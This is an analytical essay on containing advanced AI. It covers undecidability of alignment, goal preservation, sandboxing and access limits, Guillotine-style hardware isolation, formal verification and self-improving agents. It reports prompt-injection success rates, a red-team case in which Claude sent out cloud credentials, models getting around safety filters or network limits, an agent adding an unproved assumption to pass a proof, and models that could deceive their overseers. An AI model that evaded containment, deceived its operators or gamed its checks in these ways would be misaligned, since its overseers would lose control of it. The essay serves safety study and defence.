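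The theorem gives goals no advantage over barriers either. Melo and colleagues use much the same proof to show that no procedure can determine, for every AI, whether it will always behave as its developers intend, since this is also a question about what a program does. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties rather than trying to correct a system after it is built. They see this as close to the position of Max Tegmark and Omohundro, who regard provably safe systems as the only viable route to controllable AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro's plans include "compliant hardware", so Omohundro's objection to improvised barriers does not extend to every restriction on a system.

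### Proving that a changing system is safe

A more recent version of the argument deals with systems that modify themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns the current program into the next one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if Φ is general enough, no procedure can determine in every case whether a program certified as safe will still be safe after Φ modifies it. Having a second AI supervise the first does not remove the problem, because a supervisor capable of checking a general AI would itself need checking.

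Testing each new version can't give a guarantee either. In one of Gumbau Mezquita's constructions, testers try version t of a system on every input up to number t. The system passes all of these tests but misbehaves on input t + 1. The testers include that input next time, but by then the fault has moved to input t + 2. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't expect a real system to behave like this by accident. The example shows only that it is logically possible for every version to pass its tests and still be faulty.

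According to Gumbau Mezquita, effective containment always sacrifices something. Isolating a system limits what it can affect, restricting the changes it can make to itself prevents some self-improvement, and stopping it for a new check after each change takes time. If it keeps running during the check, an uncertified version is in use.

Gumbau Mezquita is pessimistic about containment, but the paper partly supports withholding a system's code, because a safety certificate lasts only while the system's behaviour stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita calls systems that have stopped changing "narrow", but a model with fixed weights could be narrow in this sense and still do many kinds of work. So the result doesn't show that a system must lose most of its usefulness to stay covered by a certificate, although checking even a fixed system may take an impractical amount of computing.

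### Building the goals in

People who put goals first also argue that a system with good goals would not need a lock on its code. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in an essay on Read the Sequences that disputes the fear of an AI deleting its own constraints. He asks of the AI's choice to delete them, "And where does that decision come from?" His answer is that the program itself makes the decision, because there is no separate self behind it that reads its instructions and decides whether to follow them. Any decision to delete a goal therefore has to result from what the program's makers originally built.

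Suppose an AI's goal is for hospital patients to recover, and it can edit its own code. It predicts that fewer patients would recover if it deleted this goal, so it leaves the goal in place. Omohundro expects nearly all systems to preserve their goals for this reason, but he lists three exceptions. A system might have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored goals. It might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use, to save memory. Or it might add a commitment to retaliate against anyone who harms it, as a deterrent.

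This reasoning doesn't protect a constraint that lies outside the system's goals. If a chess robot's only goal is to win and a separate module forbids some of its actions, the robot has a reason to remove the module because it is an obstacle to winning. Yudkowsky therefore says that developers should build an AI that consists of a conscience, rather than add one to overrule a selfish AI.

Prohibitions work poorly even when they are part of the system's goals. In the Self-Aware Systems essay, Omohundro imagines that the chess robot needs money and realises it can rob people at cash machines. If its makers give it an aversion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, it robs people further from the machine. If they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it hires someone else to rob people. Omohundro concludes that the makers have to give the robot a concern for other people from the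 beginning, because it will resist later changes to its goals.

The same resistance is a weakness of the goals-first position. A system with slightly wrong goals would protect them as firmly as a system with good ones, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it could have reasons to deceive its operators to avoid being corrected. Yudkowsky's argument also fits hand-written programs better than present-day models, because nobody writes a model's goals into its weights. If the model has goals, they come from training and may differ from the ones its developers intended.

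A system's goals can also affect which of its parts developers need to lock. Omohundro describes a register in the chess robot that counts the games it has won. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible can raise it directly and stop playing, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by changing it. Developers would have to guard the register against the first robot but could let the second read and write it freely.

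An approach that puts goals first can still include limits. Omohundro proposes that early systems should run on particular hardware, for a fixed period and with a fixed budget of energy and other resources. These limits would be part of the system's own values, so that it cared little for resources outside its budget and wanted human approval before changing itself. Such systems would probably be safe but less powerful, and people would use them to help design later systems with fewer limits.

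In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods of controlling AI into capability control and motivation selection. In Alfonseca and colleagues' summary, capability control includes boxing, inferior hardware or data, rewards that people control, and tripwires that shut the system down. Motivation selection includes programming in ethical principles, teaching a system to stay within certain limits, giving it a procedure for choosing better values, and adding AI to something that already has good values, such as a human brain. Bostrom sees capability control as a supplement to motivation selection. It may be useful while people are still working on a system's goals, but it can't replace that work unless they mean to keep the system confined forever.

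David Chalmers, another philosopher, doubted that complete confinement would be useful. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he called an AI in a simulated world from which no information could leak out "impossible, or at least pointless". People can learn from the simulation only by observing it, which lets information out and may let the AI influence them. This objection is strongest against total isolation. Keeping a system away from its training code sacrifices much less of its usefulness, because people can still read its answers.

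### Goals that are missing or unknown

The case for putting goals first depends on AI systems having fairly consistent goals. Omohundro expects they will, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A system able to inspect itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.

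This argument describes where a self-improving system might end up. It applies less to present-day models, which can pursue opposite aims in different conversations, depending on their instructions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorem may reveal little about which strategies a system with limited computing power will find. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the chess positions it searches. Unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so such a program has no reason to prevent it.

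The objection is convincing for a program that deals only with chess positions. It is weaker for an agent that works with files, accounts and servers, because that agent can reason about what its operator withholds. The agent may not need lasting goals, since a single afternoon's task could be enough to give it a reason to look for a missing credential. Only experiments can show how often models act this way.

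*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that the classic accounts take for granted that systems would want to improve themselves, and that the incentives are more complicated. Omohundro himself said in his talk that a system would want to understand itself in detail before changing its code, because a change that subtly altered its goals could have terrible results by its current standards. A system without that understanding might leave its code alone. Getting more computing power carries less of this risk, so the same system might still try to get resources.

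A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet verify a model's goals. Developers can inspect every weight but cannot reliably tell from them what the model's goals are, so they depend heavily on its behaviour in tests. Melo and colleagues note that a large enough model could in theory behave as intended throughout training and then pursue a different objective once in use. Tests during training would not distinguish this model from one with good goals. Unlike the undecidability results, this is a practical problem, and better methods might solve it for particular models.

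Some people who accept Omohundro's argument still want barriers, in large part because engineers can test a barrier before relying on it but lack a way to verify a system's goals. Omohundro would probably answthat such tests show only whether the engineers themselves can get through. That is useful evidence about a system no better than they are at finding ways through, but little evidence about the superintelligence that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

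## The case for limiting access to limit damage

Omohundro expects a capable enough system to get past whatever barrier its operators build. Engineers who build AI products can accept this and still want barriers, because a barrier that sometimes fails may limit the damage from each failure. For example, a bank that caps cash withdrawals at £300 a day still expects some cards to be stolen, but it expects a thief to leave with £300 instead of the whole balance.

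The reasoning fits in one line:

expected loss = P × L

where P is the chance that something goes wrong and L is the loss if it does. Training and supervision mostly reduce P, while access restrictions mostly reduce L. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance over a year of losing all the money it can reach. If it can reach an account holding £1,000,000, the expected loss is £50,000. If its operator moves £1,000 into a separate account and gives it access only to that, the expected loss is £50. To get the same result from training, a developer would have to bring the 5% down to 0.005%, and would then need some way to measure so small a rate.

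In May 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed account any AI company has given of its own restrictions. The company calls L the "blast radius" and reports that P has fallen steadily as models and safeguards improve, but that L grows as models become more capable and reach more systems. It lists three sources of trouble: users who give harmful or careless instructions, models that do something nobody asked for, and outside attackers. Better models do not clearly reduce unrequested actions, because they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Limiting access has the advantage of working the same way against all three sources.

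### Three arrangements for three kinds of user

Anthropic restricts its models differently in each of its three main products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a container, a lightweight sandbox on Anthropic's servers that disappears with its files when the session ends. The code cannot access the user's computer, but it can reach the container's contents and any outside services the user has connected. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot work directly on files where the user keeps them. The remaining risk is mainly to Anthropic's servers and other customers' data, so most of the preparation for launch was ordinary security work on networks and internal logins.

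Claude Code, a programming assistant, runs on the user's own machine because it needs access to their files and tools to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved nearly all of these requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox that allows changes only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. This arrangement reduces Claude's usefulness the least, but it also leaves Claude with the most access. Claude can still damage the project, and it can read files outside it unless someone sets a further limit. A program outside the sandbox can also run a command without the sandbox's protection if the user agrees, so the user has to understand the command.

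Users of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, often cannot judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The code can access the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the real computer. It could still destroy everything in the selected folder, and each service the user connects adds to what it can access.

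The virtual machine takes longer to start than the other sandboxes, and in the first version a failure at startup made the whole product unusable. The monitoring software that companies run on their employees' computers also cannot monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as watching them happen.

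### Credentials that the model never holds

In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher deceived an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude could access the employee's cloud credentials, and in 24 of 25 attempts it sent them to an outside address. The model's safeguards detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only restrictions on Claude's environment could have prevented the loss, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing traffic.

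An instruction such as "never share this password" works only if the model notices every time the instruction applies and follows it. If the password is not in the environment, the model cannot send it, whatever it decides. Cowork, for example, keeps the user's credentials in the real computer's password store and gives each session a temporary token with narrower permissions, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

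Withholding a credential from a model protects the credential better than it protects whatever the credential gives access to. If a separate program holds an account's password and acts on the model's behalf, the model cannot copy the password but may still be able to misuse the account through that program. The program therefore needs its own limits on which requests it will carry out.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

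Gray Swan, a security firm, tests how often models follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material they read, an attack called prompt injection. According to Anthropic, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

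1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is higher than the measured figure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan test that allow the same comparison for an earlier model.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
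| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5 to 6% |

The most likely explanation is that a model is weak in some situations and strong in others, so further attempts where it is strong add little. For example, if each attempt had a 1% chance of success in a tenth of situations and no chance in the rest, the average success rate would be 0.1% for one attempt but 6.3% after 100. Rounding could explain the whole gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%, but it could not explain the gap between 99% and 63%.

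Either way, a risk of one in a thousand became a risk of about one in eighteen, and the attacker decides how many attempts to make. Heavy use has a similar effect without any attacker. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company, Claude Opus 5 tried to finish the user's task by getting around safety filters or network restrictions, or by using a service illegitimately. A rate of 0.01% would still be 100 cases per million responses. Claude Code also has an automatic reviewer that stops about 83% of overeager actions. If its errors were independent, it would have only a 16% chance of stopping ten such actions in a row.

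An AI system that keeps trying is more likely to get past a defence that works by probability, but its thousandth attempt to read a missing credential fails for the same reason as its first. A fixed barrier of this kind tends to hold completely until someone finds a flaw, which they can then usually use every time. A low failure rate in the past is therefore weak evidence that no flaw exists.

### Old walls and new doors

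In Anthropic's experience, the flaws were mostly in software it had written itself. The virtual machines, container software and filters built into operating systems all held. Other companies have used these for years, and skilled attackers have had years to try to break them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three faults in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it asks first.

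A more instructive failure involved Cowork's egress control, a list of internet addresses that code in the virtual machine may contact. The list had to include Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to run. That service also stores files for any customer with an account, and an outside security researcher showed that a user's files could end up in a stranger's account. The virtual machine had worked as intended, and so had the list, since the files went only to an approved address.

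Anthropic used to think of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant". Approving an address allows everything a program can do there. An operator who lets an assistant contact a bank's website to check a balance also lets it reach the transfer page, unless something else blocks that page. Anthropic responded by checking whose session a request belongs to as well as where it is going.

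Experience at one company cannot establish that old components are safe. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxing and virtual machine products in a public database of security faults and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. New faults were still appearing fast enough to suggest that there were many more. More recently, OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment in July 2026, according to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026). Long use is therefore weak evidence of how a component would fare against a model that finds faults faster than people do.

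### Containers for more dangerous systems

The 2017 guidelines sort containment by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Light containment is cheap and easy, and includes firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment costs more, but stays within the same order of magnitude. It might involve using special hardware or stopping a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a system that might exploit any theoretically possible weakness. It could mean placing the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, or limiting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers.

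All three of Anthropic's arrangements count as light containment under this classification. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment would probably not be enough for a superintelligence, but would be useful against weaker systems and against a breakthrough that researchers had not yet noticed. They expected competition to rule out heavy containment because a team that adopted it would fall behind.

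Babcock and colleagues proposed a container with several layers built from different tools, so that a fault in one layer would not compromise the others. Tripwires in the outer layers would shut the system down if, for example, it had modified itself. The system should not be able to read the tripwires, or it could study them for gaps. They also recommended hiding information about the container, reasoning that researchers control everything the system learns from. That assumption suited the game-playing programs of 2017 better than it suits present-day language models. They intended the container as a temporary measure for testing systems until developers could build ones that did not need it.

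*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a machine for running models that might threaten humanity. It builds on the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. On an ordinary computer, a hypervisor shares processors and memory with the programs it confines, and those programs can sometimes infer what it is doing from small differences in timing. Such leaks are called side channels. Guillotine would close many of them by running the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, examine or alter its memory, and cut its power, but the model's cores would have no wired path to the hypervisor's memory.

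The hardware would also prevent the model's cores from creating new executable code or changing existing code, to stop a system from improving itself while running. This is close to the strict rule against a system accessing its own code, but a program already in place could still treat ordinary data as instructions.

Anything entering or leaving would pass through a "port", a channel to one device. The hypervisor could monitor and record the traffic through each port, and could close the port. A Guillotine machine would identify itself to any computer it contacted, so that the other computer could handle the connection with caution. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine machines, so that models could not work together to improve one another. The design has six levels of isolation.

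| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | The operators restrict inputs or outputs, or record more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but stays on for examination |
| Offline | The processors lose power and a mechanism disconnects the cables |
| Decapitation | The mechanism damages the cables, so that people must replace them |
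| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the machines and the building's equipment |

Seven administrators would control the level. Three of them could tighten it, but relaxing it would take five, so a model that had won over four still couldn't get its restrictions lifted. If the control console and the hypervisor lost contact, the machine would go offline automatically. Under the legal part of the design, governments would require dangerous models to run on such machines, inspect the sites in person for tampering or added hardware, and reduce the liability of companies that complied.

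The design relies on a detector to recognise when a model is misbehaving, but Mickens and colleagues leave open how the detector would work. At the standard level, a model that the detector missed could send out whatever its ports allowed. The design was also only a proposal, with no working machine to test, and Mickens and colleagues acknowledged that they were speculating about systems that did not yet exist.

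### How far proof has come

Mickens and colleagues wanted the hypervisor checked by mathematical proof, which covers every possible input rather than only those somebody thought to test. The model for such work is seL4, an operating system core of about 10,000 lines. Computer-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, its code matches its specification and a program running on it can read or change only what its permissions allow.

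Amazon has since applied the method to ordinary commercial computing. In December 2025, its cloud division, AWS, announced that it had proved correct the part of its hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. This component became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's newest processor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The engineers made the task manageable by moving isolation into a small separate program. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must call this program to carry out any operation that touches a customer's data. The proof is about 330,000 lines long.

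Its confidentiality part uses an idea called noninterference, which Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains with two small machines. Each has a public number, which an observer can see, and a private one. Suppose both public numbers are 0 and the private numbers are 0 and 1. If a program sets the public number to 1 whenever the private number is 1, the machines look different and the observer can tell which private number is 1. Setting both public numbers to 1 regardless would reveal nothing. The theorem is that if two states look the same to an observer before any step, they still look the same afterwards, apart from information the specification allows out.

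AI has made such proofs much quicker to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small operating system core that universities use for teaching. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. The proof covers the final machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. It also shows that an unverified program running in xv6's sandbox cannot corrupt the core or change any files except those it was given already open.

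A proof holds only under its assumptions, and several of these matter for containing AI. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, its proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code on one family of processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of startup code work correctly. They do not cover leaks through timing, and they assume that no device with direct access to memory misbehaves. Graphics processors, on which most large models run, are devices of this kind, and Babcock and colleagues had already identified them as a hard case because their controlling software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine. Amazon's proof had a similar gap in 2026. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on it, list the management of PCI devices, which include most graphics processors, among the parts still to be verified.

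Engineers can narrow some of these gaps. *Granite* (2026) extends proof to the processor's circuits and what they leak, although people must still trust a roughly 700-line description of how the processor should behave, a model of its memory, and the proof checker. Amazon instead addresses some side channels through design. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that customers' virtual machines never share the processor parts through which such leaks usually occur, the same remedy as Guillotine's separate cores.

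The specification is harder to check, because a proof shows only that the code does what the specification requires. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that passed every proof although its specification was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Tests on the larger versions exposed the mistake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their theorem about crash recovery guaranteed nothing, because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk. One of their agents had recorded the problem in a long document that they had not read in full. Another agent, stuck on a bug it had not recognised, changed the operating system's code and added an unproved assumption to get past it. When AI writes the proofs, a checker can confirm the reasoning, but people still have to read what the theorem claims and assumes.

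*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that organisations may weaken a specification to meet a release date, and that a proof can confirm a system respects a boundary even when the boundary is in the wrong place. Cowork's list of approved addresses is an example of the second problem. A proof that traffic went only to approved addresses would have been correct, but it would not have stopped the files from leaving.

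### When the remaining access is enough to do harm

Limiting a system's access caps the damage it can do at whatever harm its remaining access allows. Alhindi tested this by running agents on the seL4 kernel and giving each one only the functions its task required. The test used simulated banking and workplace chat, with 249 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions, each repeated three times. Restricting the agent to the functions it needed cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%. The model, fooled by the planted instructions, made 2,095 calls to functions it did not have, and the kernel refused all of them.

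Every attack that succeeded under the tighter limits used only permitted functions. About half sent money to the attacker in tasks where the agent needed to be able to pay a bill, because the permission to make payments did not specify who could receive them. In a harsher test, a hostile script took complete control of the agent, and the limits still stopped 73% of attacks. With no attacker present, the agent completed 58% of its tasks under the limits and 68% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are probably near the best case, because Alhindi took each agent's permissions from a model answer to its task. An operator who had to grant permissions before knowing the task would grant more. The prototype also ran in a configuration that seL4's proofs do not cover.

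Limiting each agent can also leave a group of agents only weakly limited. Alhindi built an accounts department of five agents and checked it against Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three things: reading material from outsiders, seeing private data, and taking actions or sending information out. Each agent obeyed the rule, but they passed text to one another, so the department as a whole had all three. In 40 trials with a malicious email, its instructions reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and 7 times that agent changed a supplier's bank details. No money was misdirected in the trials, but the next payment might have been. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that extracted only the invoice details, and the instructions never got through. A keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) argues more generally that every component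 can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

Defenders of access limits can answer much of this objection by making the limits more specific. An operator can restrict payments to known suppliers, cap the amount, or require one agent to approve a payment and another to make it. These measures work best where the operator can describe a legitimate action in advance, and less well when the useful product is advice, research or software, because the harm may come from what people do with it. A confined model has no access to the customer's computers, but a program it writes will have whatever access the customer gives it.

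Limiting the loss from each failure also does not limit the total loss. If 100,000 copies of an assistant can each lose £1,000 and all share a weakness, the possible loss is £100 million. Some losses have no obvious limit, since nobody can recall a secret once it is public. In such cases the developer may have to withhold the model itself. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose potential for damage it judged too high for release. It expected to release models of similar ability more widely once organisations had strengthened the critical systems they run and its own safeguards had matured.

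## Whether a system's own code can be fenced off

Payment caps and lists of approved addresses limit the damage a system can do, while a lock on the system's own code is meant to stop it from becoming more capable. The lock works only if every way the system could improve requires access to the locked code.

In the narrowest sense, a system's "own code" means the weights and harness files of the running copy. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, gives a wider list of the lasting parts that an agent's improvement can change, including the model, the harness, the environment the agent works in, and the "improver", the process that makes the changes. The paper counts memory and skills as part of the harness, and many agents add to these during ordinary work. An agent that indexes a shared folder to speed up later searches has improved its environment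 without changing its code.

A developer can enforce the narrow reading, but it leaves a system other ways to improve. The wide reading covers nearly everything that matters, but it would stop an assistant from keeping notes, and an assistant that can't retain what it learns from one day to the next is much less useful. Most of the dispute is about how much the narrow restriction achieves.

### Building another system instead

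Omohundro suggested that a robot locked out of its own code might build a second system. Critics of the rule have made this their main argument. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A system that can improve its own design knows how to make an AI system better than itself.
2. That knowledge applies equally well to a separate system.
3. A system with some aim has a reason to want a more capable system that pursues the same aim, wherever it runs.
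4. The system can get the computing power, data and other resources that the separate system needs.
5. A lock on the original's code takes away neither the knowledge, nor the reason, nor the resources.
6. Therefore the lock does not stop improvement.

Runaway improvement requires only that each system can build a better one, whether or not the new system's code is based on the old system's code.

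The first two premises are hard to attack. A system that doesn't know how to improve an AI can't improve itself either, so the lock would be unnecessary. The third is weaker. To build a successor with the same aims, a system has to give its aims to another system, which human developers can't yet do reliably. Editing its own code is less risky because most of the system stays the same. A cautious system that was locked out of its code might therefore decide not to build a successor. But a system that only aims to finish a task may not need a successor that shares its aims, because a capable helper could be enough.

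Defenders of the rule mostly dispute the fourth premise. They argue that building a system from scratch takes far more computing power, data and skill than editing an existing one. Having to start over would seriously hinder a system that is not yet superintelligent, which is the stage when people still hope to contain it.

A common rule of thumb shows the size of the obstacle. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

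C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each word or part of a word, and D is the number of those pieces in the training text. Suppose N is 50 billion and D is 20 trillion. Training then takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. One advanced AI chip that managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days, but a system could hardly use ten thousand chips for 17 days without somebody noticing the bill. Changing a line in a harness takes a few seconds on a laptop.

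### Skill at AI research in late 2026

Lack of skill has quickly become less of an obstacle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research, using the same coding agent to run the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, meaning it reached the same score with about 43% of the computing power. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. Sherburn also gave the models their problems, so the test doesn't measure how well they choose problems, which is a large part of research.

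Models have done less well on tests of broader research ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

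A developer who relies on a system's lack of skill has less margin than it may seem, because the developer needs an upper limit on that skill. METR's hardest tasks had already failed to establish that limit for Mythos 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

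A more direct test of successor-building is to ask an agent to train a model. Developers first train a raw "base" model, which is the expensive stage, then turn it into a useful assistant in a cheaper stage called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents small base models to post-train and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At the speed assumed above, that is about 1/400,000 of the computation in the training example. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% on a set of tests, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Agents sometimes did better than the developers when the target was narrower. One agent's model scored 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for the official model.

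*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports later results on the same benchmark for a method called Meta-Train.

| Base model | Before post-training | After post-training by the agent | Official version | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5% | 30.0% | 44.8% | 63% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 23.0% | 46.6% | 44% |

These models have three or four billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the largest ones, and someone else had already paid for the expensive stage of training. The reply to the successor argument therefore still holds for a system that has to build a leading model from scratch, mainly because of the computing power required, but it is much weaker for a system that can start from a model someone else has trained.

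### When changeable data works like new code

A system may not need a successor if it can change its behaviour without changing its code. A spreadsheet program's code stays the same, for example, but anyone who can type formulas into the cells can make it calculate a payroll or play noughts and crosses. Locking that code therefore does little to limit what the spreadsheet does.

In general, suppose a fixed program F reads stored data d and an input x, and produces F(d, x). Some programs, called interpreters, read their data as instructions. If F is an interpreter, then for any program P there is some data p such that

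F(p, x) = P(x)

for every input x. Someone who can write p can therefore make F behave like any program at all, within the limits of its memory and speed, while F itself never changes.

How thoroughly a developer can check a piece of fixed code depends on how many different behaviours the changeable data can select. A thermostat that stores one target temperature between 5 and 30 degrees, in half-degree steps, has 51 possible settings, and a developer can check every one. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given as data, so it has too many possible behaviours for anyone to check.

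A language model with frozen weights is much closer to the interpreter than to the thermostat, since new instructions, notes or tools can greatly change its behaviour. Suppose a coding agent wastes an hour because a project's tests run only with an unusual setting. It makes a note of the setting, reads the note the next day and finishes in five minutes. The system has become better at its job without any change to its weights.

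Tools change an agent more than notes do. If an agent writes a program that searches a large project quickly, and the harness makes that program available in later sessions, the agent has gained an ability it did not have when the developer tested it. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own scaffolding, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. Editing the harness directly changes an agent even more, because the harness controls what the model reads and what happens to its requests.

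Frozen weights still limit how capable a system can become. Better notes and tools help a model use more of what it learned in training, but they can't give a weak model the judgement of a much stronger one. Experiments with agents that rewrite their harnesses give some idea of how much a system can improve within that limit.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system started with one coding agent, which consisted of a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen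 agent studied records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to produce a new agent. The new agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it still worked and could still edit code.

The agents could change their own Python code, which covered their tools, instructions and way of working. They could not change the model's weights, the archive or the method of choosing parents, and they worked in a sandbox with time limits. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining the model because it would have needed too much computing power, the same obstacle that protects against a system training its own successor.

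The share of problems the agents solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes without benefiting from them itself, and progress soon tapered off. So the improvements had also made the agents better at improving agents. The improvements also helped when the model was changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the problems in the original harness and 59.5% in the best evolved one.

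Even so, the best agent only matched a leading open design by human engineers, and one run took about two weeks.

A rule against an agent changing its own code might not have prevented any of this, because each change produced a new agent and left the parent unchanged in the archive. For software, editing oneself and building a successor can be the same operation, with the name depending on whether anyone keeps the old copy. Building the successor also took few resources, because it called the same model as its parent and needed no new weights.

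In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed another restriction. In the earlier system, people wrote a fixed procedure that determined what kind of improvement each agent looked for. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too.

| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, coding in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
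| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting which research papers a conference accepted | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents | Writing reward functions for a simulated robot (scored out of 1) | 0.060 | 0.372 |

Part of the gain on research papers came from correcting the first agent's answer format, which had given it a score of zero. The gain is also less dramatic when compared with an existing agent designed by people, which scored 63%. More importantly, the improvement procedures that hyperagents developed on papers and robots also helped them produce better graders of mathematics, a subject they had not worked on. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

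Similar systems have become common. *Self-Harness* (2026) had models propose limited edits to their own harnesses and kept only the edits that passed a test. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *SIA* (2026) updates the harness first and then the weights, so the weights are not off limits in every system.

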